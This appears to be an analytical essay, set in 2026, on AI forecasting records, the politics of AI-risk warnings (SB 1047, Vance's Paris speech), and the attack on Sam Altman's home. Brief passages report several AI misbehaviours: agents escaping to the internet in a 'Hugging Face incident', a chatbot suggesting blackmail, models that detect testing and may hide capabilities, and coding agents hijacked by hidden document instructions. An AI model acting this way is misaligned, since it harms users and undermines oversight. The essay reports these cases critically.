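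The AI 2027 scenario has done fairly well so far. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%. The scenario's biggest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI, and Lifland and Kokotajlo saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

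However, the authors are grading their own predictions. Before the August grading, they removed some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. Progress on the coding benchmark had been slow, so part of the apparent improvement may come from removing them.

In November new evidence brought the dates forward again. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR estimated that a combined score on many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed.

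Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if it could have only one. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

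Within nineteen months the authors had moved their dates two to four years later and then brought them forward again. They deserve credit for revising in both directions, since forecasters who only ever postpone probably started out with a bias. But the exact year in a forecast that changes this much is a poor basis for planning, and the latest change rests heavily on a number that METR itself called a guess.

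### Most forecasters expected too little

People who expected slower AI progress have made worse predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take between six and eighteen months would have predicted progress well.

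Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasters expected a lower score, but AI reached 94% by September. Most forecasters also expected AI to be able to reliably complete software tasks of about three hours by the end of the year, and it could do so by April. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion a year in July.

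The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. Their median estimate was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something similar in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

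Todd's article is not neutral, because he was scoring himself among others and had argued in print in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. The errors also share a cause. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and many forecasters expected progress to slow at least partway to the earlier trend. It didn't, so they were wrong about almost everything at once. That is closer to one large mistake than to a dozen separate ones, and it does not prove that the same people will underestimate progress again.

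Insiders have made failed predictions too. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by August and marked four as missed. Hinton had said that AI would make radiologists obsolete, and Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by then. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but the misses by company heads fit Todd's finding that such leaders' predictions tend to be somewhat early.

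Sceptics were also right that AI would have little effect on economic growth or employment by now, as most forecasters, including Todd, expected.

### A good record on capability is not a record on harm

All of these forecasts concern what AI can do or how much it earns. A forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe by a certain date also requires an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is once the capability exists. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then if it does. She puts the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence by 2031 at 2%. If Todd's results persuade her to raise the first figure to 60%, her total rises to 6%. She then has good reason to worry three times as much, although Todd's results are not evidence about how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

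AI 2027's accuracy about revenue and coding likewise makes its dates more believable, but hardly affects the credibility of its darker ending. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that he expects AI to take over and wipe out humanity by default, and gave roughly 25–30% odds to a better future that he describes. These forecasts have to be judged by his arguments about what superintelligent systems would want.

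The few forecasts of harm that can be checked so far have had mixed results. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes a co-author of AI 2027 acknowledging that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. The Hugging Face incident looks more like a success for those who warned about loss of control. But the science writer Philip Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. She says people could have switched the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. The incident is therefore better evidence that companies can be careless with capable agents than that nobody could stop one.

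### False alarms in other fields

Whether people stop listening after false alarms is a separate question from whether they should. Weather forecasters have long worried that they do, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and matched their answers to records of past warnings in their counties. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they had taken shelter or other precautions. Most also overestimated how accurate the warnings were.

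But people may misremember or exaggerate what they did. Lim and colleagues also cite earlier work by Simmons and Sutter, who found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with more false alarms, after allowing for storm strength and warning time. Casualty counts are more reliable evidence than survey answers, so false alarms probably do some harm, though other studies have found no effect.

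How forecasters word a warning also seems to matter. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's advice. Participants made worse decisions when the advice gave false alarms very often or almost never. A slight reduction in false alarms made no clear difference. Adding the probability of frost made people more willing to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

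According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people lose faith in volcano alerts fastest when they treat each one as a yes-or-no prediction and the predictions keep failing. They can also forgive a false alarm. In 1976, authorities evacuated the area around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, and no eruption followed, but later reviewers judged the evacuation justified. Officials who failed to warn people before the eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia have faced criticism ever since.

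Tornadoes and eruptions sometimes happen, which reminds people why the warnings exist. People have no such reminder for extinction caused by AI, so they may be less patient with false alarms about it. The advice to state a probability probably carries over better to AI, and it also protects the person giving the warning. In one of the ten experiments in *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), people judged someone who had warned of a danger that never came. They considered her more trustworthy and less to blame if she had said how likely it was.

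Many people with doubts say nothing. Caviola and colleagues asked 500 AI researchers to imagine warning the public about two AI risks that deserved equal preparation. The researchers were more afraid of criticism for warning about an unlikely but severe risk than about a likely but moderate one. This is a problem because a severe danger is worth warning about long before it becomes likely. The LessWrong essay gives the example of a shepherd for whom losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm. Up to ninety-nine false alarms are then worth it to stop one real attack. A commenter adds that the neighbours who run to help may value the flock much less, and so will stop coming sooner. The essay recommends keeping detailed scores of people's predictions instead of denouncing every alarm that comes to nothing.

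### Who gains from a warning

People who distrust a warning often ask who profits from it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, answers that AI companies do. Cigarette makers fought regulation in the 1950s by asking for more research into the harm their product was doing. Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives do the reverse, dwelling on a future catastrophe to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and to make themselves seem the only people able to control what they have made.

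Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and then did not pause. European Commission documents on AI risk from 2021 never mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 von der Leyen spoke of extinction, praised the industry's voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. This fits his theory, but ChatGPT also appeared between 2021 and 2023 and would have given officials new worries whatever executives said. Kayser-Bril adds that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this to show how new the AI companies' trick is, but it could equally show that frightening the public is usually bad for business, which would make a sincere warning more plausible.

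Ball makes a more careful version of the charge. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but that alarm can still work as salesmanship, since a technology able to end civilisation must be very powerful. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. The article also mentions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of extinction in a 2014 book. That was years before companies had chatbots like ChatGPT to sell, so they did not invent the warning, though they may have amplified it.

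Ball is more convincing when he complains that hardly anyone asked how Hubinger arrived at 10%. He goes too far when he suggests that a figure nobody has calculated is not a real probability, because people sensibly put odds on elections and other unique events. But such odds deserve weight only if the forecaster can give reasons for them or has a good record, and an interviewer should ask for one or the other.

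The opposite accusation is that wealthy donors are paying for the alarm. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Some of the effort now goes into popular videos. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, and 1.6 million for one video it paid someone else to make.

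Money can clearly buy a warning a larger audience. But it poorly explains the dislike Sacks complains of, because the Seismic Foundation, itself part of this movement, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI. Hank Green, whose science channel made a sponsored video for ControlAI, said afterwards that he leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone is silly.

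The pressure to attract viewers may distort the message more than donors do. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described making one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views.

Optimists have financial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, which tend to be worth more if governments don't restrict them. Sacks has started a political fund, and Meta and OpenAI back others that campaign against restrictions. Ball notes that hype about AI's benefits also gets little scrutiny, including the forecast by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

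It is often hard to tell which position a speaker's financial interests favour. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest donors to AI safety, were also early investors in Anthropic. Their opponents say that the regulation they favour would help Anthropic against its rivals, but a long pause would presumably cost them money. Kokotajlo denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the companies. He worries that many are too close to the companies to propose anything that would really hurt those companies. If he is right, people should look for self-interest in the remedies a speaker leaves out as much as in the danger he describes.

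A speaker's motive affects how strongly a warning counts as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. If a scientist with nothing to gain would warn about it 80% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, her warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 31%. If an executive who profits from alarm would give the same warning 90% of the time either way, his warning should leave the estimate unchanged at 10%. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that AI is safe because the people warning about it are selling something, or that it is dangerous because the people offering reassurance are.

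Todd's scoring shows how that mistake can mislead people. When he argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, many people accused him of falling for executives' hype. Executives had a reason to exaggerate, since investors pay for fast progress, and they did exaggerate a little. But people who ignored them for that reason ended up further from the truth than people who allowed for a delay of up to a year.

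Motives matter most when outsiders can't check the evidence. METR concluded that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but 凤凰网 points out that the public version of METR's report omits the evidence for this. Readers have to trust METR, which relied partly on internal data from Anthropic, and Anthropic has an interest in how fast its models appear to improve.

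## Whether alarm causes political backlash and violence

Even a sincere warning can do harm. Critics of alarming language say that sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 made AI risk a partisan issue and left governments deadlocked, a view Amodei took in his January essay. They also say that people who hear that AI will kill everyone may try to kill the people building it.

According to the political claim, campaigners provoke a backlash when they talk about AI in language that sounds like religion or science fiction and demand something drastic, such as a worldwide halt. Politicians and voters start to associate any concern about AI with people who talk like that, and then with one party. The other party then rejects the concern because of who holds it, and even modest laws fail.

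Some warnings about AI were extreme in both language and demands. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But the early reaction did not follow party lines. Within days, a reporter from Fox News, a conservative channel, read out Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone would die while questioning officials of a Democratic administration at a White House briefing, and people in the room laughed.

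### SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, shows the extent to which the later steps of the chain occurred. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to be able to switch off the models they controlled and to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists yearly audits and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours.

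SB 1047 made fairly moderate demands. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its safeguards mostly amounted to "have a policy at all, tell us what it is and then follow it". Supporters differed in how alarmed they sounded about the veto. Mowshowitz opened the same post by saying that the fight was over until either supporters made a comeback or it was "over for humanity". *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release by three campaign groups that officially backed the bill, called the veto a "setback for responsible AI development".

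Fortune (2024) attributed the bill's national attention to vocal resistance from Silicon Valley. Some of those opponents used alarm too, warning that the bill could send start-up founders to prison. The bill did include a perjury penalty, which Wiener removed in August along with a proposed state division for frontier models, as Bustamante recounts in a European legal bulletin.

Her vote counts somewhat support the idea of a growing party split. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In late August the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9. Senate opposition therefore grew even though Wiener had softened the bill, and the chamber also had nine Republicans by then. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists four sponsors, all Democrats.

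Yet the two camps did not match the two parties. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the Republicans Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis among the yes votes in the Assembly. Democrats held more than 60 of the Assembly's 80 seats, so at least a dozen Democrats did not vote for the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, opposed it, and eight California Democrats in Congress asked the governor to veto it. Elon Musk, then campaigning for Donald Trump, supported it.

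Gavin Newsom, the governor who vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, is also a Democrat. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether the model was being used for critical decisions.

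One part of Newsom's veto message fits Amodei's complaint about demands that go beyond the evidence. Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and he contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks". Better evidence of danger might have persuaded him, but nothing in the message suggests that a calmer tone would have. He also began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which gave him reason to listen to them regardless of what anyone said about extinction.

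Newsom's later decisions make the extinction warnings look even less important to his veto of SB 1047. In October 2025 he vetoed another AI bill, on protecting children from chatbots, which had nothing to do with human extinction. Two weeks earlier, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, he had signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower law on catastrophic risk. New York passed its own law that December, and in September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on independent audits of AI. The failure of SB 1047 did not stop California from legislating on catastrophic risk, and the bill may even have helped the later laws by familiarising legislators with the subject.

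### The Paris speech

National politics fits the claim better. On 11 February 2025, Vice President Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. An earlier summit in the series, at Bletchley Park, had focused mainly on catastrophic risk. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's closing declaration. By then a leading Republican associated the word "safety" with his political opponents.

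But Vance's speech gave other reasons for this. He criticised European regulation and said that AI must be free of ideological bias. He also said that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. The Republican platform of July 2024 expressed similar concerns and promised to repeal President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". That order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but it also dealt with discrimination and workers' rights. Republicans who disliked the order may have been thinking more about bias audits and Biden than about superintelligence.

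A change of government would have ended much of Biden's AI policy anyway. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI along with dozens of others on unrelated subjects. To show that alarm about extinction made the difference, one would need evidence that he treated the AI order worse than orders on subjects that had prompted no such alarm.

Competition with China had also become more urgent. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Vance spoke two weeks later. An American politician who feared losing the race to China would have had good reason to reject new rules even without Yudkowsky's warnings.

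Leading the Future, a group of political action committees (PACs, which raise money to influence elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. That was too late to explain a speech given in February 2025, though Andreessen and other investors had backed Trump during the 2024 campaign. The group's money could help explain why Congress has done so little since the speech, because a member who proposes strict rules now risks facing an expensive campaign against them. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports regulation. Both groups back candidates from both parties, which would be surprising if AI risk had become a party issue.

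Companies also spend money to influence AI rules unrelated to extinction. After Newsom vetoed the bill on chatbots and children, its main sponsor proposed a California ballot measure on the issue. OpenAI drafted a competing measure and pledged $10 million to a committee on AI and child safety that had no other funder as of April 2026.

These explanations can all be partly true, and sensational warnings may have made it easier for Vance to mock safety. But even without those warnings, a new president who disliked his predecessor's rules, a Chinese rival and a wealthy industry would have been enough to produce most of what happened.

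### Whether the reactions of 2026 fit

Alarming language does not seem to have set Republicans against the whole subject of AI risk. Coxon's warning in September 2026 was more alarming than most of what politicians heard in 2023, but Ted Cruz, who had previously championed a plan to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules, responded by calling the risk "scary as hell". Republicans had not been united in opposition before Coxon's warning either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that plan from a budget bill, an effort led by Republican Marsha Blackburn. Vance had read AI 2027 within months of his Paris speech.

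A defender of Amodei's account could answer that it was about alarm without evidence. In 2023, campaigners were asking politicians to believe in systems that did not exist yet. By September 2026, politicians had read about the Hugging Face incident, which also swayed sceptical conservatives in Engagious's dial tests. On this reading, the cause lost some credibility because of the early warnings, and later events restored it.

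That defence is reasonable, but it makes the claim much weaker. Polarisation that disappears within three years, as soon as there is some evidence, is less harmful than lasting polarisation. It is also hard to distinguish from ordinary disbelief, because people with no view on a distant danger will answer polls and vote in much the same way whether or not a campaigner has offended them.

Gridlock is also distinct from partisanship. Congress had still not passed a federal law on frontier AI at the end of November, although members of both parties said they wanted one, and some of the fiercest arguments, over whether a federal law should override state laws, were between Republicans. Congress has also failed for years to pass a general law on data privacy, which hardly anyone describes in apocalyptic terms. Its general difficulty in passing laws may be enough to explain why it has not passed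 one on AI.

### The argument of August 2026

In January, Amodei blamed other people's warnings for a backlash against AI safety, in which alarm led people to take the danger less seriously. In August an investor, Gavin Baker, blamed Amodei's warnings for a backlash against AI, in which people became so worried that they stopped companies from building data centres. These effects are nearly opposite, but both could happen, to different people.

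Baker spoke on *All-In*, the podcast David Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that Baker feared public hostility would damage the industry and weaken America's lead, and called on Amodei to present AI more positively. Baker also said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself did not directly address the claim, and repeated his accusation that Anthropic seeks regulatory capture by using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow.

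Amodei replied in a long post on X. He did not think he or any other AI leader was the main cause of the public's negative view, which he called "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not win back that trust, but that curing cancer might. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. On regulatory capture, he said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, for instance by exempting companies below a certain revenue.

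He is probably right about the main cause, since extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in Seismic's research. His warnings about employment are harder to dismiss, because people do worry about jobs, and he had said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Baker's proposed remedy looks weaker than his diagnosis, because Engagious's participants did not believe the optimistic script.

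Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that Amodei also endorsed a central regulator like FINRA, a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and inspects them. The brokers fund it, and a government agency supervises it. Sacks called any such agency a "DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, which is known for long waits for driving licences. He predicted "long queues" of AI models waiting for approval, which would handicap the United States against China, since China would not accept the same limits. He added that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize".

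Kahn thinks the joke works against Sacks, because most people are glad that somebody licenses drivers. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who likes to say that a sandwich shop in San Francisco has to follow more rules than OpenAI. Kahn notes that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He points out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's.

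Unlike restaurants, American AI companies are racing a foreign rival, so delays could shrink their lead. Suppose they are six months ahead of Chinese companies and approval of each new American model takes two months. If they keep working on the next model in the meantime, their lead in released models falls to four months and stays there, however many models they release. If the agency has too few inspectors and the wait keeps getting longer, Sacks is right and the lead will eventually disappear. A regulator that inspects companies continuously, as FINRA does, need not delay each model. How much such an agency would reduce the American lead therefore depends on its staff and procedures, which neither man described in this exchange.

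### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The claim about violence became much more prominent after 10 April 2026. According to prosecutors, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco at about four that morning and set fire to the top of the driveway gate. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges that less than an hour later he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

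When police arrested the man accused of attacking Sam Altman, he had incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document headed "Your Last Warning". Federal prosecutors say that in it he admitted trying to kill Altman, called for the killing of other AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. According to court documents quoted in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), he also wrote of "our impending extinction".

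He faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. California has charged him with eight offences, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard. The state charges could bring 19 years to life, according to Newsday (2026). He pleaded not guilty on 5 May. In July a judge set 19 August for his preliminary hearing, which decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial.

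Lawyers for the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home say he was in acute psychosis, and do not present him as a political extremist. One called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*, they describe him as a community college student with a job at a pizzeria and no criminal record, who began seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor replied that the suspect had spent weeks planning, and had rented a car and bought a gun and ammunition. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

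ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the court had heard the defendant's diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, though his lawyers were not seeking it. It is also unclear whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that detectives were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

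*Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reports that gunfire struck Altman's home a few days later, when Moreno-Gama was already in custody. In Indiana that spring, someone fired 13 bullets into the house of a city councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a sign on his doorstep opposing data centres.

### Did the warnings lead to it?

Within a week of the attack, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was asking people to speak more carefully. "Some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible," he said, and ideas of this kind "do have consequences". Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, reports that he criticised both "doomers" and people who promise everyone a beachside home, and wanted AI companies to explain better why the technology would be good for families and society.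 Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, went much further in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling the attack the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology and describing Moreno-Gama as a member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026) that people who expect the end of the world accept more risk and feel less bound by ordinary moral rules, because any act seems small beside the catastrophe it might prevent. She notes that Moreno-Gama told the makers of a podcast before the attack that AI would probably end the human race, and she thinks this belief later led him to Altman's house.

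Her parallels are less convincing than the mechanism. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", called industrial society a disaster for humanity in a manifesto he wrote himself, so his case shows that a violent man can hold apocalyptic beliefs, not that hearing other people's warnings made him violent. Islamic State used prophecies of the last days to recruit, but it also told its followers to kill. The Zizians, a cultlike group that grew out of online circles worried about AI, are a closer parallel. Investigators link them to six deaths, and in March 2026 a judge ordered a mental competency examination for their leader, Jack LaSota, according to CP24's *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026). But their best-known victims, a landlord and a border patrol agent, were not building AI.

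Abrams also cites a poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. She uses it to show how common apocalyptic thinking is, but it also shows that such thinking rarely leads to violence. The poll result implies that about 100 million American adults hold this belief, and if it often led to violence, the country would have far more violence than it does.

One man's motives are hard to establish, even with a full trial. Moreno-Gama evidently believed that AI threatened humanity and chose his target because of that fear, but many thousands of people believe the same and have attacked nobody. He may also have been psychotic, and people's delusions often draw on what they have been reading. The idea of violence seems to have come partly from a case that did not involve apocalyptic language about AI. KRDO, a local broadcaster, reports that he had discussed "Luigi-ing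 tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of a health insurance company.

Counting attacks would not soon show whether alarm causes violence either. Suppose that the AI industry would face an average of one attack a year without any talk of extinction, and that such talk doubles the rate. Even at the lower rate, a year with two or more attacks would occur by chance about 26% of the time. At the higher rate, a year with one or none would occur about 41% of the time. A single year's total therefore could not show whether the warnings had led to more attacks. A count of attacks on the industry would also include the Indiana shooting, although its apparent motive was a local building project.

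Safety groups condemned the attack immediately. Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public chat forum on Discord about two years earlier. PauseAI says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he posted 34 messages there, none of which explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. He held no position, joined no campaign and attended no event. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that another group, Stop AI, also said he had never been a member. If these accounts are accurate, Tan was wrong to call him a member, unless joining an open chat forum counts as membership.

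Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that such attacks would be immoral even if they worked, and that nothing hurts the cause more. There is also little reason to expect an attack to help, since several companies in at least two countries are building frontier AI and none of them would stop because an executive had died. People who believe that only an international agreement can prevent extinction have a particularly strong reason to reject violence, because it would make governments less willing to listen to them.

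PauseAI also argues that groups like itself make violence less likely. It says frightened people look for something to do, and without a peaceful movement they would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, and it did not restrain Moreno-Gama. Still, the argument is consistent with the research on fear appeals, and campaigners worried about violence might do more good by adding a petition or a public meeting to a frightening message than by removing the frightening part.

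PauseAI also complained that commentators were using the attack to discredit everyone who warns about AI. Abrams does not want that. She says it is "absolutely necessary" for AI leaders to be open about the risks, and asks only that they avoid doomerism and rely on facts instead of fear. But one of her examples of an apocalyptic narrative is Altman's Senate testimony that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". It is hard to think of a milder warning. If even this is too much, a researcher who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction has no acceptable way to say so.

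Speakers have more freedom in how they describe their opponents. A researcher can warn that a technology may kill everyone without calling a named executive a murderer. She can also give her evidence and say what lawful remedy she wants without weakening the warning. The same restraint would apply to Andreessen, who described slowing AI down as a form of murder. If violent language makes people violent, that description is as much cause for concern as anything Yudkowsky has written.

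## What complacent optimism costs

An expert's assurance that AI is safe won't lead anyone to throw a firebomb, but if it is wrong, people may come to harm years later because officials believed it and did not prepare. This can happen even if the public doubts the assurance, because it only has to persuade the people who decide what a government prepares for.

The harm builds up in stages. Suppose that in early 2025 an adviser warns a minister that AI agents might one day attack computer networks without orders. A colleague calls this speculative, and it is, because no agent has done it. So the minister hires no inspectors and doesn't ask companies for reports. Eighteen months later agents do attack a network, and she orders a law. Parliament takes a year to pass it, and engineers take another year to write the technical standards that companies must meet. If the length of the software tasks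 that agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, agents will by then complete tasks 11 to 64 times as long as when she ordered the law.

The minister could fairly call the risk speculative, but was wrong to treat that as a reason not to prepare. A few inspectors would have cost little, and by 2026 they would have known which companies let their agents use the internet. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a commentary from the American security think tank CNAS, similarly argues that although nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible, this uncertainty "does not absolve policymakers" from taking precautions against the worst outcomes.

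### What the United Nations panel found

In its July 2026 report, the United Nations panel warned that the gap between rapidly improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Part of the gap is in measurement. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Many standard tests are now so easy that they can't distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models can also detect when someone is testing them, and might hide what they can do.

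The rest of the gap is in governance. The panel counted more than 40 kinds of AI governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Many rules call for human oversight, for example, but nobody has turned that into a requirement an inspector could check. The panel thought AI agents had made the problem considerably worse, because institutions designed their procedures for software that waits for a person to approve each step. In one study, attackers hid instructions in documents that AI coding agents would read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

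The panel gave no probability for a catastrophe, and its forty members agreed with the report broadly rather than line by line. They listed questions they could not answer, including how much AI has raised the risk of a deliberately caused pandemic and how well any of the governance instruments work. The report is therefore strong evidence that preparation is behind, but much weaker evidence that any particular law would help it catch up. The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres is. He said that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urged leaders to act without delay.

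### The AI Action Plan and the states

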